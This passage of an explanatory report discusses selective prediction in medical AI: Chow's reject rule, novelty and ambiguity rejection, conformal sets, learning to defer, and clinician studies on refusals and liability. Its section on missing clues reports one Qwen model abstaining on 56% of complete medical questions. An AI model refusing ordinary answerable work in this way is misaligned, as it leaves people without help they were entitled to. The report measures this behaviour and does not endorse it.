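| 0.2 | −0.69 and 0.69 | 66.6% | 6.8% |
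| 0.1 | −1.10 and 1.10 | 47.9% | 3.7% |
| 0.05 | −1.47 and 1.47 | 32.5% | 2.1% |

The clinic cuts the error rate on the remaining lesions by more than half if it sends a third of them to the dermatologist. It has to send two thirds to get the rate down to 2.1%. A developer can make almost any program look good by having it answer very few cases and advertising only the selective risk, so a buyer also needs to know what share of cases the program answers.

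### Why Chow's rule answers unfamiliar cases

Suppose a patient has a rare tumour with x = 10. This is nine standard deviations above the average melanoma, and fewer than one melanoma in a billion billion would have a value that high. A person seeing this value would suspect a broken camera or a different disease. But the formula gives a probability of melanoma of 0.999999998, so the program answers.

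The formula is correct if the lesion has to be a mole or a melanoma. Both are very unlikely to produce a 10, but the formula only compares the two, and a melanoma is about 500 million times more likely to produce a 10 than a mole is. The formula would label a tumour at x = −10 a "harmless mole" with the same confidence, so that patient would go home.

Chow's rule is still optimal in the sense that it minimises the average loss over a population of moles and melanomas. Practically none of them lie near 10 or −10, so the decision there hardly affects the average. The program refuses to classify a rare tumour only if the tumour's x happens to fall between the two classes.

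In their survey *Machine Learning with a Reject Option*, Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues (2021) distinguish refusing ambiguous cases (ambiguity rejection) from refusing unfamiliar ones (novelty rejection). A system also needs ambiguity rejection when its model is too simple to follow the true boundary between the classes, a problem that more training data may not fix. Novelty rejection has to catch diseases missing from the training data, as well as unfamiliar cases caused by broken sensors or changes in the population over time.

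Selective risk can hide the problem as well. Suppose the developer of the skin-lesion service tests it only on moles and melanomas. The program refuses 2,000 of 9,800 lesions and gets 156 of the other 7,800 wrong, so the developer reports a selective risk of 2%. At the clinic, the program also answers 160 of the 200 rare tumours, all of them wrongly. It makes 316 errors in 7,960 answers, which is 4%, and just over half of the errors affect the 2% of patients with rare tumours, which the test left out.

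### Refusing by distance

One remedy is to measure how far a new case lies from the training examples and refuse if it is too far. In the simplified clinic, the program could refuse any lesion more than three standard deviations from both class averages, so it would refuse the tumours at 10 and −10. With images, a neural network first turns each picture into a long list of numbers, called its features, and the developer measures distances between these lists. The Mahalanobis distance extends the idea of counting standard deviations from one feature to many. The nearest-neighbour method uses the distance to, for example, the 50th closest training example. Density methods estimate how common a set of features is in the training data and refuse if it is rare.

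The distance rule misses ambiguous cases, so it has to work alongside Chow's rule. The lesion at x = 0.3 is less than one standard deviation from the average melanoma, so the distance rule would not refuse it.

Hendrickx and colleagues describe the simplest arrangement as a filter in front of the program. A developer can add one to an existing program, and it is easy to see why the filter refused a case. But the filter has no information about where the program makes mistakes.

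The developer usually sets the limit using familiar cases, for example so that the filter refuses 5% of them. That rate will hold at the clinic as long as its moles and melanomas resemble the developer's. But it doesn't show how many of the 200 rare tumours the filter will refuse. It might refuse 190 or only 10, depending on how much their features differ from those of the familiar cases. If colour dominates the features, a filter will place the pink lesions from the 2019 contest that it wasn't trained on close to a familiar class.

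Distance can also be a poor guide to ordinary errors. Heng and Soh compared refusal rules on ImageNet photographs and on altered or harder versions, such as sketches and corrupted images, and averaged the selective risk over all levels of coverage. With the CLIP model, the average was 8.4% for the usual confidence score, 9.8% for the nearest-neighbour distance and 11.3% for the Mahalanobis distance, so both distance measures did worse than the confidence score.

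Heng and Soh propose a better score based on a classical result in statistics, the Neyman–Pearson lemma. Let p_c(x) be the density of cases that the program gets right and p_w(x) the density of cases that it gets wrong. The ideal rule refuses when the ratio

p_c(x) / p_w(x)

is too low. Of all the rules that refuse the same share of correct answers, this one lets the fewest wrong answers through. Nobody knows the two densities, so Heng and Soh estimate the ratio by comparing a new case's distance to training examples that the program classified correctly with its distance to those it got wrong. They then add the gap between the program's two highest class scores.

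The combination reduced the average selective risk from 8.4% to 5.0%, and the gap alone reduced it to 5.7%. On product reviews from new reviewers, the best combination reduced the risk only from 13.9% to 13.6%.

These tests mainly concern familiar classes with an unfamiliar appearance, such as images from a hospital's new scanner. Heng and Soh report that their scores also did best on images from classes outside the list, but the guarantee is harder to extend to these images because it requires the true ratio. The training examples that the program got wrong include no rare tumours, and a case very far from all the training examples is about equally far from both groups, so comparing the distances reveals little.

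### Conformal prediction sets

Conformal prediction gives a set of possible answers instead of one, with a guarantee that the set contains the right answer in, say, 90% of cases. Machcha, Yerra and colleagues (2026), in *Knowing When to Abstain*, use a common version:

1. The developer sets aside labelled cases that played no part in the training.
2. For each of these cases, the developer calculates 1 minus the probability that the program gave to the true class. A high score means that the program considered the truth unlikely.
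3. The developer finds the value q that about 90% of the scores do not exceed.
4. For a new case, the set includes every class with a probability of at least 1 − q.

A refusing system can answer when the set has exactly one class and refuse otherwise. If q is 0.75, the set includes every class with a probability of at least 0.25. A lesion with probabilities of 0.7 and 0.3 gets both classes, so the system refuses. A lesion with probabilities of 0.95 and 0.05 gets only one, so the system answers.

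The guarantee holds even if the program's probabilities are badly calibrated, because q comes from its actual record. A weak program produces large sets. On questions from AMBOSS, a collection for medical training, Microsoft's Phi-4 needed 3.4 answer options on average to reach 90% and Google's small MedGemma needed 4.5, and sets that large are of little use to a doctor.

The 90% applies to all the sets, including those with both classes, so the program's single-class answers can be less accurate than that. Suppose 500 of 1,000 lesions get a set with both classes, which must include the right one, and 500 get a single class. The guarantee allows 100 sets to miss the right class. All 100 would be single-class sets, so 20% of the program's answers could be wrong.

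The guarantee also requires the new cases to come from the same population as the cases set aside. The rare tumour's true class is not on the list, so no set can contain it. At x = 10 the set would contain only melanoma, and the system treats a single-class set as certainty.

### Learning to defer

Chow's rule assigns every refusal the same cost, as if the dermatologist were equally reliable on all lesions. Learning to defer drops this assumption. The developer trains the system on the correct answers and on records of what experts decided, so that it can estimate who is more likely to be wrong. It refuses when

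expected loss of the program > expected loss of the expert + cost of asking.

Suppose the program is 70% confident, so its expected loss from answering is 0.3. If dermatologists get 10% of similar lesions wrong and asking them adds a loss of 0.05, the expected loss from referral is 0.15 and the program refuses. If dermatologists get 40% of them wrong, the expected loss from referral is 0.45 and the program answers, although it would have refused under Chow's rule with d = 0.2. Chow's rule is the special case in which the expected loss from referral is the same for every lesion.

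Hussein Mozannar and David Sontag showed in 2020 that, with enough data, a suitable training method will approach the best division of work between program and expert. Their result applies to the kinds of patients and experts in the records. A new dermatologist may have different weaknesses, and one already in the records may work differently when the system sends only difficult cases.

For the tumour at x = 10, the program's estimated loss is close to zero, so the system will not refer the case to the dermatologist, however good she is at recognising rare tumours. The developer could add some rare tumours to the records, and the system might then learn to refer similar ones. But those would then be familiar cases, and the next disease missing from the records would pose the same problem.

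### What no method can guarantee

In *Is Out-of-Distribution Detection Learnable?* (2022), Zhen Fang and colleagues proved that in several settings, no algorithm that trains only on familiar cases can be guaranteed to get as close as we like to the best possible detector for any unfamiliar cases that turn up, however much data it has. This limit applies to all such methods, and one of the settings is when unfamiliar cases may overlap with familiar ones.

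The simplified clinic shows why an algorithm cannot always learn the best rule when unfamiliar cases overlap with familiar ones. Two hypothetical clinics buy the same program. At one, a rare tumour is fairly common and has values of x around 0.9, in the middle of the melanomas, so the best rule might refuse many lesions in that range. At the other, the rare tumour has values around 10, and the best rule answers lesions near 0.9 as Chow's rule would. The training data are the same for both clinics and contain no rare tumours. The algorithm therefore produces the same rule for both, and that rule cannot be close to the best one at each clinic.

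Fang and colleagues also found conditions under which detection is learnable, and they argue that some practical problems meet those conditions. But a developer needs some knowledge of what the unfamiliar cases may look like, which the training set alone cannot provide. A developer can test the rule on a range of diseases outside the list, as the contest organisers did, and publish how many cases of each it refused. Such a test cannot show that the rule will catch anything unusual.

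### Refusal in intensive care

Refusal can go wrong even when every disease is on the list. Lechuga López, Shamout and Rudner (2026), in *An Empirical Analysis of Calibration and Selective Prediction*, tested programs that used patient records, chest X-rays or both to estimate whether an intensive-care patient has each of 25 conditions. The refusal rule used entropy, a measure of uncertainty that is highest when the probabilities are even, so it worked much like Chow's rule.

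The researchers used AUROC to measure how well each program ranked patients. AUROC is the chance that a patient with a condition gets a higher score than a patient without it. A value of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. They calculated it for all patients and also summarised it over many levels of refusal. If the program refused the right cases, the summary figure should be higher than the figure for all patients.

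| Program | AUROC without refusals | AUROC with refusals |
|---|---|---|
| Patient records only | 0.681 | 0.625 |
| Chest X-rays only | 0.654 | 0.643 |
| Both (MedFuse) | 0.739 | 0.705 |
| MedFuse with extra weight on rare conditions | 0.742 | 0.764 |

AUROC was lower with refusals for the three standard programs, and two other programs that combined records and X-rays showed the same pattern. Lechuga López and colleagues found that the programs were often uncertain when they were right and confident when they were wrong, especially about conditions with few examples in the data. The figures with refusals vary widely, by ±0.136 for MedFuse, so the exact size of the drop is unreliable. AUROC measures how well a program ranks cases, so a fall in it does not prove that the error rate rose.

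The usual calibration score would not have shown a buyer the problem. This score, expected calibration error, is the average gap between confidence and accuracy across groups of predictions with similar confidence. For MedFuse it was only 2.08, because errors in opposite directions cancel out and rare conditions carry little weight in the average. Giving rare conditions more weight in training raised the error to 4.88, yet it was the only change that made refusals improve the ranking. A developer choosing between the two versions by overall calibration would have picked the one that refused the wrong patients.

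A standard correction called temperature scaling left the AUROC with refusals unchanged at 0.705. It makes all of a program's confidence values more or less extreme but keeps their order the same for a yes-or-no question, so a wrong answer that had more confidence than a right one still does after the correction.

### Refusal with medical images

Programs that answer questions about medical images in words have a similar problem. *Overconfidence and Calibration in Medical VQA* (2026) tested three families of general-purpose models, with 2 to 38 billion parameters, on questions about radiology images. The models were overconfident at every size and with every style of prompt, according to *Adapt or Calibrate?* (Khanmohammadi, Thind and Ghassemi, 2026). Correcting the confidence values afterwards made the values more accurate on average but no better at separating right answers from wrong ones.

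Training can remove the information that a refusal rule needs. *Separating Capability from Confidence* (2026) examined two models after reinforcement learning that rewarded correct answers. A model from the Qwen family assigned full confidence to 1,060 of 1,061 medical examples, and MedGemma did so for all 1,061. With such values, a confidence threshold either lets practically everything through or refuses everything.

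Khanmohammadi and colleagues asked how many answers a hospital could accept without review if it wanted to limit the error rate. They tested five general-purpose models on three sets of questions about radiology, pathology and other medical images. They compared nine ways of estimating confidence, four of which came from training on everyday photographs. For each, they used half of the questions to look for a confidence limit that would keep the selective risk below a chosen maximum, with 95% certainty. This guarantee applies to the answers the program actually gives, unlike the 90% of a conformal set.

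With a maximum error rate of 20%, the best estimator gave a single guarantee across all five models for 11.5% of the answers to the radiology questions. No estimator gave one for the pathology questions. Separate limits for each model worked much better, and the three most accurate models could each answer about half of the radiology questions. With a maximum error rate of 5%, no method gave a guarantee for any model.

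Simpler ways of choosing the limit often failed. Chow's rule with d = 0.2 accepts answers with at least 80% confidence, which would keep the error rate at or below 20% if the confidence scores were well calibrated. But the error rate exceeded 20% in 12 of the 28 combinations where the rule accepted any answers. Using 1,000 labelled local examples, in this case radiology questions, and retraining one of the estimators on half of them raised coverage across the five models from 6.8% to 37.6%.

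The researchers warn that a guarantee no longer holds if the hospital changes its scanner or starts to see different patients. Their figures also depend partly on familiar images, because the radiology set has about twelve questions per image and the same images appear in both halves of the data. When they recalculated the guarantee for questions about new images, the estimators without medical training covered none of the radiology questions, while the retrained one still covered 30.6%.

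They also tested whether confidence falls when a model isn't using the image. They replaced medical images with unrelated everyday photographs and picked out the answers that stayed the same. None of the four trained estimators had given these answers lower confidence than the rest, even though these answers were less accurate. Only asking the model whether its own answer was correct produced clearly lower confidence, by 1.4 percentage points. A hospital could therefore receive a confident answer about an unfamiliar image from a model that hadn't used the image.

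The study has limits of its own. An AI model graded the answers instead of clinicians, and the five models were not medical specialists.

### Refusal when information is missing

Machcha and colleagues tested language models on about 2,000 multiple-choice questions from medical exams and training material. They removed the most important clue from each question and added an option to abstain. Removing the clue makes a case ambiguous rather than unfamiliar, as when a patient forgets to mention a symptom.

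Human annotators checked 49 of the altered questions and judged that a clinician should abstain on 38 of them. Models from the Qwen family abstained on 5 of those 38 and answered the 33 others, which they should have refused. They abstained unnecessarily on 2 of the remaining 11 questions.

A high refusal rate does not necessarily mean good judgement. On the AMBOSS questions, one Qwen model abstained in 66% of cases when a clue was missing, but also in 56% when the question was complete. Phi-4's rates were 8% and 2%, while MedGemma almost never abstained. Prompting models to reason step by step made little difference, and a built-in reasoning mode made Qwen models slightly less likely to abstain.

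The instructions may explain part of this. The models were told that only one option was correct and were asked to make their "best effort" to choose it, which pushes a model towards answering. A clinic could write a prompt that encourages refusal, but it would have to check that the model refuses the right cases, not just more cases.

Machcha and colleagues conclude that an abstain option makes models more uncertain, because their conformal sets grew when abstaining was available. Some of that growth is expected whatever the model does, since an extra option allows larger sets.

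### Which patients refusal serves worst

The results from intensive care suggest that, among patients whose disease is on the list, those with rare conditions do worst. Suppose a program estimates a 2% chance of a certain condition for each of 1,000 patients, and 20 of them have it. The program is perfectly calibrated for this group. With d = 0.2, it answers "no" for everyone at 98% confidence and is wrong about the 20 who are ill. Setting a higher penalty for a missed diagnosis would send more of these patients to a doctor, but the doctor would have to see all 1,000 to find the 20.

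Refusal can also disadvantage other groups. In *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups* (2021), Erik Jones and colleagues tested refusal on five sets of images and texts. Refusing more cases raised the average accuracy of the remaining answers, but it often widened the accuracy gaps between groups, and for some groups accuracy fell. This happens especially when a program relies on a misleading shortcut. If most patients with a collapsed lung in the training X-rays already have a chest drain, the program may learn to look for the drain. It will then be confidently wrong about untreated patients, who most need the diagnosis.

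A clinic can look for such problems by asking for coverage and selective risk separately for each condition and group of patients, provided that the test includes enough of them. Too many refusals may also delay diagnosis for patients whose cases the program keeps passing on. Even a detailed report may have no figures for the 200 people with the rare tumour. The extra weight that helped with rare conditions in intensive care cannot help them either, because the training data contain no examples of their disease.

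## What does a refusal ask of the expert who takes the case over?

In the invented clinic, the program refuses 2,000 moles and melanomas and 40 of the 200 rare tumours, which leaves the dermatologist to decide 2,040 of the 10,000 lesions. She never sees the other 7,960, including the 316 that the program gets wrong. She can't be blamed for those errors, because she had no chance to correct them. They remain the responsibility of the people who built the program, chose its limit for refusing and put it to use.

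Duin's idea that refusal hands responsibility back to the user is more plausible for the 2,040, since a qualified person now makes the decision. But she also needs enough time and information to decide well, and some of that depends on other people. A clinic therefore can't make her responsible just by adding a patient to her list.

### Four conditions for a handover

The expert has to be available in time. At ten minutes each, 2,040 lesions a year take 340 hours. If the clinic pays for only half of those hours, the queue grows and a melanoma may spread while the patient waits. The delay is then the fault of whoever planned her hours, even if she examines every patient perfectly.

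She also has to be able to decide without the program, which takes training, access to the patient, and the authority to order a biopsy. In the 2019 contest, dermatologists who had only photographs misclassified about three in four of the unfamiliar cases, so a clinic that forwards only the photograph does not give her what she needs to decide. She will be unable to resolve some ambiguous cases even with the patient in the room. In those cases she owes the patient a careful examination and an honest account of the doubt, but not a correct answer.

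The expert has to know that the program refused, and why. Only about one in 50 of the refused lesions is a rare tumour, and a rule based on confidence refuses it for the same reason as the others, which is that the program's confidence is low. If the lesion is a rare tumour and her screen reads "mole 52%, melanoma 48%", she may choose between two diagnoses that are both wrong.

Finally, she has to keep her skill. She used to see all kinds of lesions, and now she sees only the fifth that were hardest for the program. This may sharpen her judgement of borderline moles, but she gets less practice with ordinary ones, and a trainee may never learn what an ordinary mole looks like. The experiments described below took each participant about 15 to 20 minutes, so they can't show the effects of years of such work. A clinic could also give her a random 5% of the lesions the program answered, without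 showing her its answers. That would be 398 more lesions a year, including about 16 of the program's 316 errors.

### What clinicians do after a refusal

Developers often estimate how well a program and an expert will perform together by assuming that the expert treats a refused case as if the program did not exist. Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues tested this assumption in *On the Limits of Selective AI Prediction* (2025) with 259 clinicians from hospitals in nine US states. Most were senior physicians, and nearly all the rest were physician assistants or nurse practitioners.

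Each clinician judged nine written cases based on real hospital patients with acute respiratory failure. The condition has three common causes (pneumonia, heart failure and the lung disease COPD), and a patient can have any combination of them or none. The clinicians read the history, examination and laboratory results, looked at the chest X-ray, rated how likely each cause was and chose treatments. They judged the first three cases without a program. For the other six, the researchers randomly split the clinicians into two groups. One group of 125 saw the program's score for every cause, and the other 134 saw the same scores, except that for some causes the screen read "the model defers to you" instead.

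The researchers, not the program, chose what to refuse. They knew the right diagnoses and picked 28 of the program's 135 predictions; only 10% of those 28 were right. This was a far better refusal rule than any real one, so the experiment tested the clinicians rather than the rule. Before starting, the group with refusals had to confirm that a refusal was no evidence for or against a diagnosis.

On these 28 predictions, clinicians made the right diagnosis 66% of the time without the program, 56% when they saw its mostly wrong scores and 64% when it refused. Refusal prevented most of the loss of accuracy that the wrong scores caused, and it also changed the kind of mistake clinicians made.

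| Error | No program | Mostly wrong scores shown | Program refuses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missed a condition the patient had | 39% | 44% | 46% |
| Missed a treatment the patient needed | 31% | 41% | 42% |
| Diagnosed a condition the patient did not have | 27% | 43% | 21% |
| Gave a treatment the patient did not need | 40% | 55% | 41% |

Jabbour and colleagues report these results as relative increases of 18% in missed diagnoses and 35% in missed treatments. Missed diagnoses rose by 7 percentage points, from 39% to 46%, and 7 is 18% of 39. Clinicians missed 42% of needed treatments after a refusal instead of 31%, a rise of 11 points. The rise in missed treatments was statistically significant, but the rise in missed diagnoses could be due to chance. All the figures concern causes that the program mostly got wrong, so they don't describe the average patient.

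In diagnosis, refusal seems to have made clinicians more reluctant to say "yes", so they missed more conditions but raised fewer false alarms. In treatment, they missed more needed treatments and gave unnecessary ones as often as without the program. One weakness of the design is that the cases without the program always came first, so tired or hurried clinicians may have missed more towards the end regardless of what the program showed.

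Jabbour and colleagues suggest three explanations, none of which they tested. Clinicians may read a refusal as a "no" despite the instructions. They may also give more weight to the causes that still have a score, which come to mind more easily. Or a refusal may make a case seem harder and push them into slow deliberation, which some research links to more diagnostic errors. The clinicians did rate cases as slightly harder after refusals, at 1.27 on a four-point scale compared with 1.17 without the program.

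Better wording might stop experts from reading a refusal as a "no". In the skin clinic, the program refuses the whole case, so there would be no remaining scores to sway the expert. Experience may help too. Among clinicians who had used AI in their practice, missed treatments rose only from 35% to 37%, while among the others they rose from 30% to 43%. This fits Duin's demand that users train with the system first, but only 78 of the 259 clinicians had used AI in their practice, and the researchers did not test whether the difference was more than chance.

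These were also written cases in an online survey, and doctors may take more care with real patients. If the effect does occur in hospitals, a doctor who overlooks heart failure after a refusal is still responsible for her mistake. But a developer who keeps the message, knowing that it leads doctors to miss treatments, shares the blame.

### Refusals and later advice

The program in that experiment gave advice on some causes and refused others. Many real systems will do the same, and a refusal on one case may affect how the expert treats advice on the next. *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance* (Wolczynski, Liel and colleagues, 2026) studied this with 455 people recruited online.

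The participants answered eight questions about personal finance, such as which credit card to choose. After each answer, they saw a message from an AI and could change their choice. For 242 of them, the AI refused two questions in the middle of the series, with the message "No advice available". For the other 213, it always gave advice. Both groups got advice on the last two questions, and the researchers counted how often people switched to the option the AI recommended.

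The effect depended on how good people thought they were with money. Among the 30% or so who rated their financial skill highest, refusals raised acceptance of the later advice from 38.2% to 53.3%. Among the rest, acceptance fell from 73.4% to 68.1%, a drop that could be due to chance. Refusals kept the confident group's trust in the AI from falling, rather than increasing it. When this group's first answer was wrong, their acceptance fell from 56.7% early in the series to 41.4% later if the AI always gave advice, but did not fall if it sometimes refused.

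Wolczynski and colleagues think that weighing one recommendation after another is tiring, and that refusals give confident users a rest. Those users reported less mental effort, 2.1 instead of 2.6 on a five-point scale. But in the researchers' analysis, the lower effort raised acceptance by only about 2.3 percentage points, so it doesn't explain most of the 15-point difference.

These "experts" were confident amateurs rather than professionals, and people's actual accuracy did not predict how they reacted to refusals. A larger problem for applying this to medicine is that the AI's advice was always sound, so accepting more of it could do no harm. A dermatologist whose program sometimes refuses might accept its advice more readily in general, including its confident wrong answers about rare tumours. The participants had also read that the AI would give advice when its input was likely to help,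 although it refused at random. A developer who told dermatologists the same thing would be vouching for every answer the program gives, with no basis for doing so in unfamiliar cases.

### What the expert should see

Before most of these experiments, Kompa, Snoek and Beam argued in *Second opinion needed* (2021) that medical programs should be able to say "I don't know", much as a doctor with an unusual patient asks a colleague. Four of the most widely cited medical models published since 2016 had no way to do so. Kompa and colleagues saw refusal as a signal that a person should look again, and thought the program could still show its answer. Hiding the answer protects the expert from a bad suggestion, but also withholds any useful information it contains.

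In *The Clinician's Veto*, LaRocco, Tan and colleagues (2026) asked 136 US clinicians who can prescribe drugs what they would want to see when AI prescribes without a doctor's signature, as in the Utah pilot. Three quarters were physicians. Most respondents came from a single university hospital system, so their answers may reflect its habits and the tools it uses.

The respondents imagined that such a system had passed them a case because its confidence was low. In one version the case was ambiguous, because several drugs were defensible and the evidence did not clearly favour any. In the other it was unfamiliar, since patients like this one were rare in the training data. About 60% said the two versions called for fundamentally different approaches, and 23% would have handled them the same way.

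| What the screen should show | Ambiguous case | Unfamiliar case |
|---|---|---|
| The competing options, with the system's confidence in each | 71.0% | 36.9% |
| Only the patient's clinical data | 15.3% | 46.9% |

The preference makes sense because, when a lesion could be a mole or a melanoma, the dermatologist can see from the program's shares of 52% and 48% which two diagnoses to weigh. The same numbers would mislead her if the lesion were the rare tumour. Even so, more than a third of respondents wanted to see the options for an unfamiliar patient, and some wrote that they would like both displays.

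Nobody had used the screens these opinions describe. The clinicians in Jabbour and colleagues' study also understood what a refusal meant, at least when they answered the test question, and they still missed more treatments. Separate displays also require a program that can distinguish the kinds of case. The clinic's program would label the 40 rare tumours it refuses "ambiguous" and show the dermatologist the numbers that mislead her. A separate distance check might flag some of them.

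### Who sets the threshold

Of the 136 clinicians, 67.4% said they would not permit AI to prescribe without a mechanism that passes low-confidence cases to a clinician. This was the strongest answer available, so the figure may include clinicians who would never permit AI to prescribe at all. Support for AI that prescribes alone was low. It was highest, at 23.5%, for refills of low-risk drugs for patients without complex conditions, and no more than about 5% for new prescriptions.

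They also cared about how well the mechanism works. On a five-point scale where 3 meant "as safe as a system that never refers a case", they rated a system with calibrated confidence at 3.71 and one with uncalibrated confidence at 2.06. They apparently thought bad referrals would be worse than none, perhaps because clinicians might relax if they believed the system would warn them.

No single answer won a majority when respondents were asked who should set the confidence threshold below which the system hands the case to an expert. Regulators, independent clinical boards and bodies that include patients together received 59.5% of the answers, and AI companies received 5.3%.

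The choice of threshold determines how many errors reach patients and how much work the expert gets. In the simplified clinic with one measurement per lesion, raising the threshold from 80% to 95% cuts the selective risk from 6.8% to 2.1%, but the dermatologist then gets 6,750 of 10,000 lesions instead of 3,340. At ten minutes each, her work grows from 557 to 1,125 hours a year. Whoever picks 95% without doubling her hours makes it impossible for her to decide all the cases in time.

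Each candidate for setting the threshold has something to gain. A developer that charges per answer wants few refusals, while one that fears lawsuits may want many if the doctor is legally responsible for every refused case. The clinic pays for the dermatologist's time and would like to use less of it. She knows her own workload, but she doesn't see the cases that a lower threshold would leave to the program. A regulator has less to gain, but it can't know every clinic's waiting list.

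A sensible division of responsibility would have the regulator cap the error rate on answered cases and require developers to publish how many cases their systems must refuse to stay under the cap. The clinic could then choose any confidence threshold that meets the cap, provided that it employs enough experts to handle the refused cases. If it employed too few, it would be responsible for the queue. This would not help with a rare tumour that the system misclassifies with 99% confidence.

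### Should blame follow the kind of uncertainty?

LaRocco and colleagues propose that responsibility for errors after ambiguity should rest more naturally with the clinician who made the final decision, and responsibility for errors after unfamiliarity with the developer, who failed to mark the system's limits. The proposal is attractive because each party answers for what it knows best, but it works less well once the refused cases are separated from the answered ones.

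| | The program refuses | The program answers, wrongly |
|---|---|---|
| Ambiguous case | The dermatologist has to decide with care, but a careful decision that turns out wrong is nobody's fault | Whoever set the threshold accepted some errors of this kind |
| Unfamiliar case | The dermatologist decides; the developer shares the blame if the screen misled her | The developer is responsible, and so is the clinic if it knew that its patients were different |

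The proposal is right about unfamiliar cases that the program answers. If the program refuses such a case and gives the true reason, the developer has done all anyone could ask, and the dermatologist is responsible for any mistake she then makes. If the program answers an ambiguous case, she makes no final decision that she could be responsible for. Responsibility therefore depends at least as much on whether the program refused as on the kind of uncertainty.

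The distinction would also be hard to apply in practice. After an injury, the developer would benefit from calling the case ambiguous and the clinician from calling it unfamiliar, and the main evidence would be a label produced by the developer's own program. Real patients also often combine both kinds of uncertainty. LaRocco and colleagues acknowledge this objection but reply that the separation need not be perfect, and that a system with the power to prescribe has to leave some record of its uncertainty for each decision. Their reply is a good reason to keep the record, but a weak reason to use it to decide who pays.

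The survey described four cases in which a patient had a serious reaction to a drug that an AI had newly prescribed. Respondents rated how responsible each of five parties was, from 0 to 5. The cases differed in whether the AI had high or low confidence, and in whether it prescribed without telling the clinician or referred the case to a clinician who agreed. They did not distinguish ambiguous patients from unfamiliar ones, so the survey did not test the proposal.

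In all four cases, respondents gave the organisations (the AI company, the regulator and the health system) more responsibility on average than the individuals (the clinician and the patient). This gap was smallest when the AI had reported low confidence and the clinician had agreed with it anyway. The patient always got the lowest score, so the individuals' lower average doesn't show that respondents held the clinician less responsible than the company.

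The AI's confidence changed the blame only slightly. When the AI had not referred the case, respondents gave the AI company 0.29 points more blame for a confident error than for an unconfident one. When the AI had referred the case, they gave the clinician 0.16 points less if the AI had been confident. LaRocco and colleagues conclude that clinicians accept more responsibility when they know about the uncertainty and can use their judgement. The second result is consistent with this, but 0.16 points out of 5 is a small difference, and rating an imaginary colleague's responsibility is different from accepting liability oneself. One respondent wrote that they would never want to use AI if the clinician could be held responsible at all.

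In both referred cases, the clinician approved a prescription that the AI had proposed, which is closer to taking advice. None of the four cases had a clinician who received only the patient's data and decided alone, as happens after a true refusal, so the survey doesn't show how much blame such a clinician would get.

### A handover written into law

Under section 7 of the UK's *Automated Vehicles Act 2024*, an automated vehicle may have to issue a "transition demand", a call for the person in the driving seat, whom the Act calls the "user-in-charge", to take control by the end of a set period. PACTS (2024), a transport-safety group, explains in a briefing that the user must resume control when the vehicle demands it but is not responsible for how the vehicle drives itself. According to *Automated Vehicles Act 2024 one year on*, a guide by the law firm SHMA, each vehicle must have an "authorised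 self-driving entity" that is responsible for the way it drives.

| Stage | What the user must do | Who answers for the driving |
|---|---|---|
| Before a demand | Stay in a position to take control | The self-driving entity; the user commits no offence through the way the vehicle drives |
| During the transition period | Get ready and take control before the period ends | The same, until the user takes control |
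| After the period | Drive | The user, even if she has not taken over |

Under the Act, the government must set requirements so that, as far as reasonably practicable, the demand is perceptible to users, including those with disabilities, and gives them long enough to prepare and take over. The Act does not specify a number of seconds. Meanwhile, the vehicle must keep driving safely and legally. It must give a second alert when the period ends and deal safely with a user who does not respond. If it fails to do so and an offence results, the user keeps her immunity.

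The user is also protected if she takes over and an offence results from where the vehicle had put her, for example in the wrong lane. Under section 47 of the *Automated Vehicles Act 2024*, she is not guilty if she drove as well as a careful and competent driver could be expected to in the circumstances. She must prove that she was the user-in-charge and, if there was a demand, that the period had not ended, so her case could depend on the vehicle's records. These sections cover criminal offences, not compensation, and were not yet in force when the Act became law in 2024.

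A clinic could copy much of this. It could set a date by which a dermatologist must see each refused patient and remain responsible until then. It could also decide in advance what happens if no dermatologist is free. For example, it could book the patient an urgent appointment elsewhere and never send a letter that looks like an all-clear. The rule about inherited trouble would protect a dermatologist who receives a refused case after the program or the clinic has delayed it for two months.

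The Act is less helpful on the other conditions. Section 7 does not require the vehicle to explain why it is handing over. A driver can often see the reason through the windscreen, but a dermatologist can't see which diseases were missing from the training data. The Act's test of a careful and competent driver also doesn't mention lack of practice. The words "in the circumstances" may give a user some allowance for a sudden handover, but a court would have to decide whether they also cover someone who has hardly driven for a year because the car drove itself.

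## What does an advisory system ask of the expert who uses it?

If the invented clinic uses its program only for advice, the dermatologist sees all 200 rare tumours, so she has a chance to recognise them. But nothing on her screen marks the program's confident wrong answers as worse than the rest.

### Five conditions

Duin would return responsibility to the expert because she is free to ignore the advice. But that freedom is of little use if she cannot tell when to ignore it. It is fair to hold her responsible for all 10,000 decisions only if she meets five conditions, and each is harder to meet when the tumour is rare.

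| Condition | In the clinic | With a rare tumour |
|---|---|---|
| Competence to judge alone | She could diagnose the lesion without the program | Only one lesion in 50 is a rare tumour, so she has had little practice with them |
| Evidence beyond the program's output | She can examine the patient and order a biopsy | The photograph may resemble a mole, and the clue may be how fast the lump grew or how it feels |
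| Time | She can examine each patient before deciding | Nothing on the screen tells her which lesions need longer |
| Authority to disagree | She can reject the advice without having to defend herself | She has to overrule an approved product that reports 99% confidence |
| Knowledge of the training data | She knows which diseases the developer included | The program's shares add up to 100% even when the right disease is missing |

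An ambiguous mole is easier for the expert, because a split of 52% to 48% prompts her to look again. The output for the rare tumour gives no such warning, so she has to recognise on her own that it may be wrong.

The clinic controls several of these conditions, most importantly time. Reviewing 10,000 lesions at ten minutes each takes 1,667 hours a year, roughly a full-time job, compared with 340 hours for the refused cases alone. A clinic that bought the program to save money may be tempted to allow two minutes per lesion, or 333 hours a year. The expert would then be approving the program's answers more than making diagnoses, and whoever set the schedule would share responsibility for what she missed.

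The developer can easily give doctors some knowledge of the training data, for example by stating on the screen that the program distinguishes only moles from melanomas. *Physician's autonomy in the face of AI support* adds that a doctor needs the skill to fit this information into her own reasoning and to explain the result to the patient. It warns that these tools may guide doctors' decisions "more than they are aware of".

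### Support without a suggested diagnosis

An advisory program can avoid misleading a doctor by not suggesting a diagnosis at all. Richard, Mayag and colleagues (2020), in *What does it mean to provide decision support*, recommend this for everyday consultations, where the doctor is competent and responsible for the outcome. They argue that a program that suggests diagnoses adds to her work if she is the only person checking it for errors. And if it was bought because it outperforms doctors, she is unlikely to notice when it is wrong.

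They match the kind of support to the situation. A system can supply guidelines where doctors lack training and health authorities want to enforce a standard. It can recommend an answer where a program clearly outperforms every human expert. For competent doctors in ordinary consultations, they propose "adjustive" support, which gives the doctor the patient data she needs when she needs it and leaves the diagnosis to her. The idea grew out of work with the public hospitals of Lyon, where researchers observed endocrinologists and analysed more than 12,000 logged events from their consultations. Choices such as what to prescribe depended heavily on the data the doctor had gathered by then.

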